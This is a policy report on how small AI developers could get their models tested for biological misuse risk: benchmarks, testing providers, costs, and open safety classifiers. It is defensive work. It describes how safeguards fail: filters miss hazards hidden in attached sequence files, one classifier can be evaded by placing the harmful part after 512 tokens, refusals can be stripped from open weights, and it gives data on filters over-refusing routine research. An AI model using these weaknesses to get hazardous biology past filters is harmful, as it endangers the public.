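| Write a threat model | AI 800-1 | $10,000 | A biologist, and possibly restricted threat information |
| Set a condition for release | AI 800-1, on marginal risk | Included above | A numerical cut-off |
| Run benchmarks | AI 800-2 | $5,000 | Held-out questions |
| Remove refusals and test again | Free software, and the Forum's advice on tools | $10,000 | Hazardous tests of tool use |
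| Red-team for 100 hours | AI 800-1 | $10,000 | Biologists, and a secure place to keep their findings |
| Write the report | AI 800-1 and the STREAM reporting standard | $8,000 | Someone to decide which details are too dangerous to publish |

With $20,000 for legal advice, the total comes to $63,000. This leaves out private test questions and a human uplift trial, and the company should say so in its report.

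The threat model describes who might misuse the model, what they would try to do and where the model could help them. Two engineers can draft one in a week from published sources. They might distinguish between a novice who needs a whole process explained and a trained biologist who is stuck on one step. The engineers can't tell which scenarios are realistic, so the budget includes 20 hours of a biologist's time. Even the biologist may not know which groups are trying to obtain biological weapons, since governments keep most of that information secret.

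The company bases its release condition on marginal risk. It will publish the weights if the model, with its refusals removed, does no better on biology tests than the strongest open-weight model already available. This comparison needs many questions. If both models score around 50% on separate sets of 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 questions each, it falls to about 4 points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces it further.

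Suppose the company's model scores 6 points higher than the older model on 1,000 questions. The difference is probably real, but the company cannot determine from the general guidance whether it is dangerous, because the extra correct answers might concern ordinary cell biology or the steps where would-be attackers usually fail. The company therefore spends its red-teaming budget on the topics where its model did better. For each topic, a biologist tries to get a useful answer from the model and compares it with the older model's answer.

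If the biologist finds nothing worrying, the company can publish the weights and explain its reasoning. Otherwise, it can host the model on its own servers with a classifier, or retrain it without the worrying material. It should choose before release, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards. AI 800-1's advice on preventing theft and responding to misuse is also less useful once the weights are public, so safety depends almost entirely on the tests done beforehand.

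The report should name the tests and the model version, give the scores with and without refusals, describe how hard the testers tried, and list what the company did not test. The prompts that produced dangerous answers belong in a restricted annex. A small company may have nobody trained to decide what to restrict, so a public body could review reports before publication.

### Where guidance fails

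Most of this guidance reflects the practice of large laboratories, partly because they have done most of the work. Asking them for advice is reasonable, but their methods rely on security staff, hosted products and a series of earlier models. A public body could test draft guidance by giving it to a few small teams and recording where they get stuck. If a 15-person company can't complete a step, the publisher can supply the missing material, offer a cheaper method or say plainly that the step is only for larger developers.

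Vague thresholds do more harm, because they leave a developer to decide for itself what is safe enough. AI 800-1 leaves each organisation to define the risk it will not accept. OpenAI's framework refers to "meaningful" help for novices, and Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to "significantly" helping people with basic technical training. Even the $1.9 million laboratory trial was too imprecise to show whether a model doubles a novice's chance of success, which is one possible definition of "meaningful".

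There are good reasons to hesitate before publishing a maximum score, because developers could train their models to score just below it and nobody knows which benchmark score corresponds to a given chance of an attack. Comparing new models with existing ones avoids this problem but can let the accepted level rise gradually. If every new release may score 3 points above the best open-weight model so far, ten releases could raise that level by 30 points without anyone deciding that the total increase was safe. A better rule would compare new models with a fixed set of reference models that experts have studied closely, and change the set only after a new review.

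Guidance also goes out of date quickly and can take months to revise. The Forum's 2025 brief on safeguards included data filtering, but a year later the Forum warned that further training or tool use could partly restore what filtering had removed. NIST took almost six months to revise AI 800-1, and the comment period alone for SP 2400-801 lasts 90 days. Publishers could keep the stable parts, such as how to write a threat model, in a main text and put test names, reference scores and known weaknesses in an annex that they update every few months.

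Finally, voluntary advice can become compulsory in practice. NIST's recent guidance on AI, including the ten incident-handling practices described in Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, has no legal force of its own. But Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes how, over more than a decade, NIST's security publications have become part of what regulators expect. Federal contractors must now implement one of them, SP 800-53. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practice. If those developers' customers begin to expect the same of every supplier, a small company could have to follow the full list of practices even though no law requires it.

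Legislators can limit this effect by protecting developers that follow the guidance without penalising those that find another way to be safe. Ohio took this approach to cybersecurity in 2018. Its law gives a business that follows a recognised framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches, but does not make the framework a minimum standard or make businesses liable for ignoring it. A similar law for biological testing would need a shorter deadline for adopting revisions. Ohio gives businesses a year to adopt a revised framework, and an AI developer with that much time could keep its legal protection while using tests that were long out of date for its model.

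## Offering biological misuse tests as a service

A testing service could supply several things the 15-person company still lacked after following the published guidance, including held-out questions and a secure place for its biologists' findings. The company would first have to find a tester willing to accept it as a client, and it would still have to do part of the work itself.

### From application to retest

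A sensible service would start with a short application in which the developer describes the model, says how and when it plans to release it, and attaches any scores it already has. The developer could take most of this from its threat model and benchmark run. It should apply well before training ends, because a test that includes red-teaming is likely to take longer than the usual gap between finishing a model and releasing it.

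The tester and the developer then agree on which versions of the model to test, which kinds of misuse to look for, what result would count as worrying, and who will see the findings. The developer needs to bring its threat model and a person with the authority to delay the release. If the tester keeps its standards private, small firms are at a disadvantage, because a newcomer has to guess what they are while a company with a regular contact there can ask. When CAISI, the American testing centre, announced new agreements in May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that its testing standards were unclear and quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, who said the centre would need to publish what it was testing for.

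To test a hosted model, the tester needs access to the product as users will get it and to a second version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals prevent the tester from measuring what the model can do. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). A small developer has to provide a stable connection, enough computing to serve the testers, and an engineer to fix faults. If it plans to publish the weights, it can give them to the tester early and let the tester remove the refusals. A developer that is nervous about sharing its model may eventually have another option, since CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential.

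The tester should run the cheapest tests first. If automated benchmarks show that the model is no better at biology than older models that anyone can download, the tester can reasonably stop there. Otherwise, it moves on to agent tasks and then to red-teaming by biologists. During testing, the developer must leave the model unchanged and answer technical questions, since a wrong setting can make a model look less capable than it is.

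The tester then writes a full report for the developer and a shorter one that is safe to publish. The developer should check both for factual mistakes but should not be able to remove a finding because it is embarrassing.

Fixing the model is the hardest step for a small company. At the chip prices assumed earlier, retraining its 30-billion-parameter model from scratch without the worrying material would cost about $5.6 million in computing. Building a new classifier and hosting the model behind it would cost about $200,000 up front, plus running costs. A free test could leave the company with written evidence of a danger and no affordable way to remove it. Testing a partly trained version would help, because the company could change its training data before spending most of the money.

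For a retest, the developer submits the new version of the model and a list of what it changed. The tester repeats the parts that the model failed and adds some ordinary biology questions to check that the changes have not made the model useless to students and researchers. A hosted model needs more than one retest, because the developer can change the safeguards at any time.

### What the tests measure

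*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse the right questions. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Of the 398 hazardous prompts, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to discuss with any ordinary user, and 149 cover research with both good and harmful uses, which it should discuss only with verified researchers. The other 144 prompts are harmless, though some are close to a dangerous subject. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the hazardous prompts and 0% on the harmless ones.

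The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three other models voted on whether each answer contained the substance of what the user had requested, and they were unanimous about 96% of the time. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model with the highest refusal rate, refused 47.1% of the 398 hazardous prompts and answered about 210. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most hazardous prompts, answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless ones and wrongly refused about 34.

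These scores can change quickly. Marshall and colleagues ran four hosted models in May 2026 and again on 2 July:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes Gemini's rise to new refusals at the level of the API, the connection through which other software uses the model. All four models answered almost as many harmless prompts as before, so Google made Gemini stricter with very little effect on legitimate users. Because of the changes, a certificate based on the May results would have been misleading for three of the four models by July.

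BioTIER is cheap to run. Ten runs of its 542 prompts would cost about $270, assuming each answer costs 5 cents to generate and mark. But the test covers only direct, single questions, so a jailbreak may still work on a model with a high score. It also counts a wrong answer to a hazardous prompt as a failure to refuse, even if the answer would be useless to an attacker. A small developer whose model scores badly should therefore find out how much the model knows about biology before it pays for fixes.

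Better refusals in a small company's model keep little information from a determined user while highly permissive models remain available. The most permissive model in the study answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts on its own. Refusals would matter more if the company's model gave better answers than the permissive ones, which is another reason to test ability as well as refusal.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests what models can do with software tools. Eight models were given three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, writing a program for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA, and a more sensitive task related to biosecurity controls. Biologists with programming experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks, and every model beat the median expert on all three. The researchers also used programs written by an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, to run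 a real robot, which assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. A human assistant set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. The experts had at most five hours per task, could not use AI, and received $200 for each task they finished. Their average scores were between 20% and 33%, and some of their errors were in programming rather than biology. The results are good evidence that models can do specialised work at a computer, but weaker evidence about whether a novice with a model could do the laboratory work. On the sensitive task, three of the models refused every attempt, so measuring their ability would require versions with fewer safeguards.

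The government itself recently contributed to DualChem, a held-out chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISSI, which chose the subject. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but FedScoop reports that the researchers found no such pattern. A developer can't use DualChem to find out whether its model is dangerous in biology, but the project shows that a company and a government body can build a private test together. Scale says it could repeat the process in other fields.

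### Who will test a small developer's model

CAISI has the closest relationship with developers. MeriTalk reports that it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It appears to have no public application process for smaller developers that want the same service.

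Smaller organisations can apply to join NIST's consortium on AI measurement, which is open to any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST expects to review new applicants about twice a year. Members sign a research agreement and work on measurement methods together. Joining could be a good way to meet CAISI's staff, but it does not entitle a member to have its model tested.

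NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform, launched in July 2026, is more open. Anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model, and NIST (2026) promises to test submissions in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. The platform keeps its test data private and publishes the scores of named models. However, it will accept only a very limited number of models in its first phase, and it does not yet test for biological misuse. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos.

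The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed weaknesses that UK AISI found in their 2026 models. Its most useful contribution for a small developer may be Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Marshall and colleagues used Inspect to run BioTIER, so a team that learns the software can run the same kind of test itself.

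SecureBio supplies several of the others. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a research contract with CAISSI, part of a contract to deliver biological evaluations for the EU AI Office, and assessments of unreleased models for leading laboratories. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several of those laboratories. A small developer can request BioTIER, which SecureBio gives to AI developers and researchers after verifying them. SecureBio has not advertised a price for BioTIER or for a full assessment.

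Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, aims to develop ways of evaluating models before release and to share the results with other researchers. Philanthropists fund it through the Audacious Project. RAND's *Canary* lists no application process or price, so a small developer should treat the project as a source of methods for now.

| Supplier | Who can use it | Price to the developer | What it tests | What becomes public |
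|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Five large companies have agreements; no open application found | No fee reported | National security risks | Little, since the administration halted its reports in June 2026 |
| NIST's AITE | Anyone who accepts the rules, while places last | No fee listed | Three scientific and video tasks, none on misuse | Scores of named models |
| UK AISI | Anyone can use Inspect; known tests include OpenAI and Anthropic models | Inspect is free | Frontier models and their safeguards | The software, and some findings in developers' own reports |
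| EU AI Office | The office itself is the contractors' customer | Terms not known | Biological abilities, among other risks | Not known |
| SecureBio | Checked developers can request BioTIER; known clients for full assessments are leading laboratories | Not advertised | Refusals, knowledge and agent tasks | Papers and a public tracker of refusals |
| Canary | No application route given | Not given | Methods for testing before release | Plans to share its results |

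The 15-person company could therefore get Inspect today and would have a fair chance of getting BioTIER. It would have no obvious source of free red-teaming by biologists, the part that is hardest for it to do alone.

### Testing open-weight models after release

A government can test a published open-weight model without the developer's help. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, describes a notice in which NIST looked for companies that could host newly released open-weight models quickly so that CAISI could evaluate them. NIST wanted a host that would not keep the test data, and considered reserving the contract for small businesses.

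This kind of testing reaches developers that would never apply, including foreign ones. It also produces the reference scores that a small company needs to judge marginal risk. But it comes too late for the developer to withdraw the weights. If the tester finds something serious, it can still warn other companies and the security services, and the developer can fix the next version.

A testing centre needs separate budgets for tests that developers request and tests of models that are already public. Requested tests give developers a chance to act before release, but if the budget is shared, a busy centre will be tempted to spend its time on famous public models. A centre that tests a model after release should also send the developer its results before publishing them. The company hosting the model may have set it up incorrectly, and a small developer could lose customers if the centre publishes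 wrong results.

### Twenty evaluations and half the budget

Suppose a full biological evaluation costs $250,000. That might cover $100,000 for 1,000 hours of work by outside biologists, $100,000 for 25 weeks of staff time, and $50,000 for computing, secure facilities and the report. Twenty evaluations would cost $5 million.

Twenty evaluations would take half of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation for this year. The centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, which raises this year's total to about $15 million and lowers the share to a third. In either case, the same budget also pays for cyber testing and work on foreign models and standards.

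Demand could easily exceed 20 models a year. The RAND review covered 37 families of open-weight models released over 16 months, or about 28 a year. Testing one model from each family would cost $7 million a year. Full evaluations of all 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's survey would cost about $300 million, which would be wasteful because many of them pose little danger.

More funding would pay for more evaluations, but staffing would limit how many could be done. A bill before Congress would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, and an earlier draft of another bill would have authorised $100 million. If the centre still spent half its budget on these evaluations, it could do 40 a year with $20 million or 200 with $100 million. But 20 evaluations already need 20,000 hours of biologists' time, or about 11 people working full-time. Two hundred would need more than 110 people, and METR has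 said that people are scarcer than money.

A provider can test many more models if it screens them first. Assuming automated tests and a short report cost $10,000 per model, a provider with $5 million could screen 200 models for $2 million and spend the remaining $3 million on 12 full evaluations. Most small developers would then get a useful answer, and biologists could concentrate on the models that scored unusually high in the screening.

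### Choosing who goes first

Rationing by capability puts the most dangerous models first. The executive order of June 2026 does this for hacking. Under its voluntary scheme, officials use a classified test to identify especially capable models, then ask participating developers for access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the scheme for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Developers also cannot plan for a threshold they don't know, and the administration has refused to release key documents about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

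A biological version would work better with a published procedure and a private set of questions. It should select models for full evaluation by their scores on a biology screening test rather than by the computing used to train them. The provider should also fully evaluate a few randomly chosen low-scoring models, in case the screening test misses an important ability.

Queues like AITE's are easier to understand and harder to manipulate, but they don't give priority to more dangerous models. They can also favour large companies. If five large companies each submit three models a year, they will use 15 of the 20 annual places. A developer that joins behind 40 other models will wait two years, and by then its model will be obsolete. Limiting each developer to one model in the queue at a time would stop large companies from taking most of the places, but it wouldn't shorten the wait when many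 small developers are in the queue.

Charging a fee would discourage frivolous applications and could pay for more testers. But a fee that covered the full cost would take 2.5% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 million, recreating the disadvantage the service was meant to remove. A provider could charge large companies the full price and small ones a token amount, as long as paying more did not get a company tested sooner.

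The fairest arrangement is probably free screening for everyone, followed by full evaluations for the models with the most worrying results. The provider could choose between models with similar scores by date of application. It could also reserve some places for small developers, because a large company that has to wait can hire its own biologists.

### Proposals to widen access

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends two policies that would give developers a stronger reason to seek testing. The first is liability protection for developers that submit their models and address the risks that testers find. The paper also recommends that the government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. A small company that a single lawsuit could bankrupt might value the liability protection more than a large one would.

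Both ideas could backfire if they took effect before the public tester had room for smaller developers. If only the five companies with CAISI agreements could get tested, only they would gain the legal protection and the right to sell to the government, and the law would add to their advantage over smaller competitors. Legislators could avoid this by letting a developer qualify through another approved tester, or by completing a standard set of tests itself, if the public tester could not start within, say, 60 days.

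The law would also have to define what it means to address a risk. A developer that hosts its model can add a classifier and ask for a retest, but an open-weight developer has to address the risk before it publishes the weights. The protection should not cover dangers that the developer concealed, and it should end when the developer changes the model substantially. Without these limits, a company could pass a test with a safer version, release a different one and keep its protection.

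Other proposals would increase the number of testing organisations. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, which would check models that developers submit voluntarily and give a seal of approval to those that pass. The draft federal bill that would have given CAISSI $100 million would also have directed it to license such organisations and required frontier companies to use one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Assignment could help a newcomer with no contacts among auditors. But private testers would recruit from the same small group of biologists, so new organisations would not add much capacity until someone trained more people.

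University groups need tests designed for protein and DNA models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISSI lead evaluations of the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. That would cover academic developers that have no budget for testing.

Tools that developers can run themselves would reach the most people. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools. He set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI. But in biology, part of any such tool would have to stay private.

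AITE offers one way around this problem. NIST accepts private datasets as well as models from outside organisations, so a biosecurity group could submit a biological test and let NIST run it on any developer's model. NIST would first have to change its rule of publishing every model's score by name, because a public ranking of biological abilities could help an attacker choose a model. It could give the exact score to the developer and publish only whether the model did better than a fixed set of older models. It could also delay publishing that result until the developer had finished fixing the model.

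## Supplying open safety classifiers and hosting

When a test shows that a small company's model is dangerous, the cheapest fix is often to host the model behind a safety classifier. Several large companies offer free classifiers, but these do poorly on biology, and a developer still has to install and tune one.

### Where a classifier sits and how it decides

A developer can put a classifier before the model, after it, or in both places. An input classifier reads the user's request and can block it before the model starts to answer. An output classifier reads the answer before the user sees it. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the technical description of its free classifier Llama Guard 4, explains that output filtering lets the model try to handle a bad request safely, and blocks only answers that are themselves harmful. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations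 than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

Output filtering also delays answers. Chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it, but most open classifiers need the complete answer. The developer can hold the answer back until the check is finished, or use a classifier that checks each token as it appears. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does this, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

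Some classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.4 and a harmless question about storing vaccines scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, 0.35 blocks only the harmful request, and 0.2 blocks both. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both recall and false refusals. This is worthwhile only if harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones.

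Qwen3Guard has three labels instead of a score: safe, controversial and unsafe. A developer can block controversial material (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode). Neither mode is always better. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest version had an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The benchmarks define harm differently, so a developer can't simply copy a setting that worked elsewhere.

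### Installing and tuning one

Open safety classifiers can run on affordable hardware. Mistral reports in *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* that its classifier fits on a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, and TechInformed reports the same of the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Mistral doesn't host Shieldstral for customers, so a developer has to run it on its own or rented machines and send every request, every answer, or both through it.

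If the classifier accepts a policy, the developer's next job is to write one. Mistral recommends asking a single yes-or-no question and stating the context and desired strictness separately. The wording matters in biology because the answer to "Is this about dangerous pathogens?" is yes for most vaccine research. "Does this ask for help making a pathogen more harmful?" is closer to what the developer wants to block.

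To choose a threshold, the developer needs example requests labeled as harmful or legitimate. Its own traffic can supply the legitimate ones. Harmful biology requests are harder to find because the groups that write them restrict access, though SecureBio's BioTIER prompts are one possible source. The developer can then decide how many false refusals it will tolerate, set the threshold to match, and measure recall on examples it did not use for tuning. It should repeat this whenever it changes the classifier or its policy, or starts serving a different kind of user.

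### The free classifiers and their suppliers

| Classifier | Supplier | Parameters | How it covers biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Names them in a category for indiscriminate weapons |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | Applies a policy that the developer writes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Applies a policy that the developer writes |
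| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Has a general category for violence and weapons |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | 4 billion in version 3.5 | Does not name them in its standard categories |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion | Does not name them in its standard categories |

Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard all have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Meta's licence for Llama Guard 4 is more restrictive, but its main commercial limit applies only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

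A nonprofit called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) supports some of this work. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed it in 2025 with $27 million so that smaller platforms would not each have to build their own moderation tools. It helped OpenAI test and document gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community for people who use such models. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is an advantage for a small developer, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep improving the model. ROOST works on online safety in general, so it would need biologists before it could maintain a biology classifier.

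### LatchBio's test of six classifiers

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes an August 2026 test of all six classifiers. LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, used 33 tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a disguised pathogen genome, and 40 routine research tasks. It pasted the data files into the requests, ran each task three times and took the majority verdict. It gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy and ran the other four with their standard categories.

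| Classifier | Concealed hazards caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its most aggressive threshold | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard | Not stated | 35% |
| WildGuard | Not stated | 28% |

Llama Guard 4 had the best recall, but this may mean little because it flagged so many tasks. Its flag rate was 21 points higher for hazards than for ordinary biology, but with only 73 tasks, the margin of error is also about 21 points, so the test barely rules out equal rates. Llama Guard 4 classified 43 tasks correctly, while a classifier that flagged nothing would have classified 40 correctly. LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall score of about 28%, which seems to be an error, since the rates in the table imply 52%.

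The classifiers often flagged requests under the wrong category. Over the repeated runs, Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and three times to concealed hazards. It caught most of the hazards under "code interpreter abuse", probably because the requests contained scripts or data files. Qwen3Guard labelled a project to control malaria mosquitoes as sexual content. The legitimate tasks refused by the most classifiers all mentioned a recognisable disease or hazard.

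Shieldstral's results show why changing the threshold can't fix a poor classifier. It gave concealed hazards an average score of 0.005 and routine tasks an average of 0.072, so it generally rated the hazards as safer. Given one randomly chosen task of each kind, it would score the hazard higher only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance.

When given long DNA sequences, WildGuard sometimes repeated the same line or invented sequences instead of giving a verdict. Developers need a rule for such failures. *Qwen3 Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes a sensible one, which is to treat an unreadable verdict as unsafe.

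There are several reasons not to generalise too far from this test. LatchBio has an interest in the subject because its customers lose time when a classifier blocks their work. The tasks were unlike some of the classifiers' training material. Mistral warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on disguised text and very long documents. A developer might also get better results from Llama Guard 4 than LatchBio did by rewriting the category descriptions for a particular use, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to do.

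The results are still a good reason not to rely on any of the six classifiers to catch a disguised biological request. Scores on general safety tests don't help a developer choose among them. In Mistral's own comparison on ToxicChat, Shieldstral scored 84.1 and Llama Guard 4 scored 51.0, but Llama Guard 4 did better on LatchBio's biology tasks.

### The large companies' filters have the same weakness

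LatchBio took its tasks from the larger set in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which tested commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some of the paper's researchers work at LatchBio. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic. In a routine counterpart, the user asks for molecules that bind to cobra toxin, a step in developing antivenom.

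In tests of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the wording of the request triggered both kinds of refusal.

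Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more of the hazards. But the filters blocked so many of these requests that the evidence is weak.

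The design of the test explains part of this pattern. The specialists gave many routine tasks alarming words and kept obvious warning terms out of the hazardous ones, so any system that relies on wording would do badly. On BioTIER's direct questions, by contrast, most models refused very few harmless prompts. Filters can therefore work fairly well against people who ask openly but badly against people who hide a hazard in a data file, and giving small developers the large companies' filters would not fix that weakness.

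### A specialist trained on 600 prompts

A narrower classifier can do much better on the task it was made for. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built BioSafe-Guard to recognise requests to design toxic proteins. They took a language model already trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts. BioSafe-Guard has 340 million parameters, about one thirty-fifth as many as Llama Guard 4.

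BioSafe-Guard blocked 98.9% of 631 new toxin-design prompts and 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3, an older version of Meta's classifier, blocked about 84% of the toxin prompts and 11.3% of the harmless ones. The toxin prompts were fairly explicit requests, which probably helps explain why a general classifier did better here than in LatchBio's test.

The 98.9% figure probably overstates how well BioSafe-Guard would do in a real product, because the researchers wrote the training and test prompts in much the same way. When they reworded harmful requests to look like legitimate research, detection fell to 92.0%. According to its published description, BioSafe-Guard was not trained on other languages, role-play or requests spread over several turns. It reads only the first 512 tokens, so a user could evade it by putting the harmful part after a long introduction. It also covers only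 toxins, so a developer would need a separate safeguard for viruses and bacteria.

A small company can't put BioSafe-Guard in a product, because its developers give the weights only to individual researchers they have vetted, under a licence that forbids commercial use. The result is more useful to a funder, as evidence that a small set of well-chosen examples can produce a cheap classifier for one narrow danger.

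### What happens in a million requests

Harmful requests are rare, and this makes even a moderate false-refusal rate expensive. Take a service that receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and apply Llama Guard 4's rates from LatchBio's test:

- Of the 100 harmful requests, it would catch 76 and miss 24.
- Of the 999,900 legitimate requests, it would flag 55%, or about 550,000.

Only about one flag in 7,200 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 25 people a year.

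Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false alarms, because most people ask about things like recipes, emails and code, whereas LatchBio's testers chose biology that looks risky. If 1% of the requests resembled LatchBio's routine tasks and the classifier never flagged anything else, it would raise about 5,500 false alarms. In Meta's own English test, which covers 13 kinds of harm, the classifier had a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11%. At those rates, it would catch 69 harmful requests and raise about 110,000 false alarms in a million requests. A company that sells its model to biologists should expect results closer to LatchBio's.

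A general service should aim for a false-refusal rate well below 1%. At the 0.05% that Anthropic achieved, a million requests would produce 500 flags. A test with 40 routine tasks can't confirm a rate that low, because a classifier that passed all 40 could still wrongly refuse about 7% of legitimate requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 legitimate requests with no false refusals.

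Checking in two stages, as Anthropic does, can reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a version in which small, fast classifiers pick out biology content and a reasoning model judges it against a detailed policy. A small developer could copy the design with free models, but LatchBio's results suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard would be a weak second stage for tasks with concealed hazards. In 84% of its runs on such tasks, its written reasoning concluded that the request was legitimate.

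### What a public biology classifier would need

A public body could build a classifier for biological misuse and supply it to small developers. Most of the work would be preparing the training examples. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. If two biologists each labelled the same 20,000 examples at three minutes per example, the labelling would take 2,000 hours and cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. With another $200,000 for engineering, the first version would cost about $400,000, roughly what two developers would spend on engineering if each built its own.

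The examples should come in pairs that look alike but need different answers, such as a request to make a toxin more potent and a request to block the same toxin. The Qwen Team used this method for general safety, matching a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that its classifier would not learn to flag the word "make". In biology, the same method could stop a classifier from treating every mention of Ebola as a threat. The biologists should also mark which requests are acceptable only from verified researchers, because a service for those researchers needs different limits from a public chatbot.

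The text of a request does not show what an attached sequence does, so a public classifier needs a companion tool that compares sequences with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, as DNA suppliers do when they screen orders. A developer could keep the cost down by running this tool only when a request or answer contains a sequence.

Access to much of the training data would have to be restricted, since it would contain realistic harmful requests and explain why each one is dangerous. Whether to publish the weights is a harder choice. Publishing them would help every small developer, but it would also let an attacker download the classifier and privately test requests until one got through. Quan and colleagues publish their training code but restrict access to the prompts and weights. A public programme could do the same, as long as it gave companies access and allowed commercial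 use.

The classifier would also need an owner with a budget for as long as developers depend on it. The owner would collect reports of missed hazards and false refusals, add new examples, and publish each version's error rates on a held-out test. One engineer and 1,000 hours of biologists' time would cost about $300,000 a year. ROOST has experience supporting shared tools, and SecureBio has biologists and test prompts, so a partnership might be quicker than a new organisation. If nobody will pay for the upkeep, a funder should hesitate to release the first version, because developers may go on trusting it after attackers have learned to evade it.

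### Free hosting for developers who check their users

A classifier protects a model only while the model's host keeps the classifier on, and nobody can ensure this once the weights are public. Paying for hosting may therefore improve safety as much as supplying the classifier.

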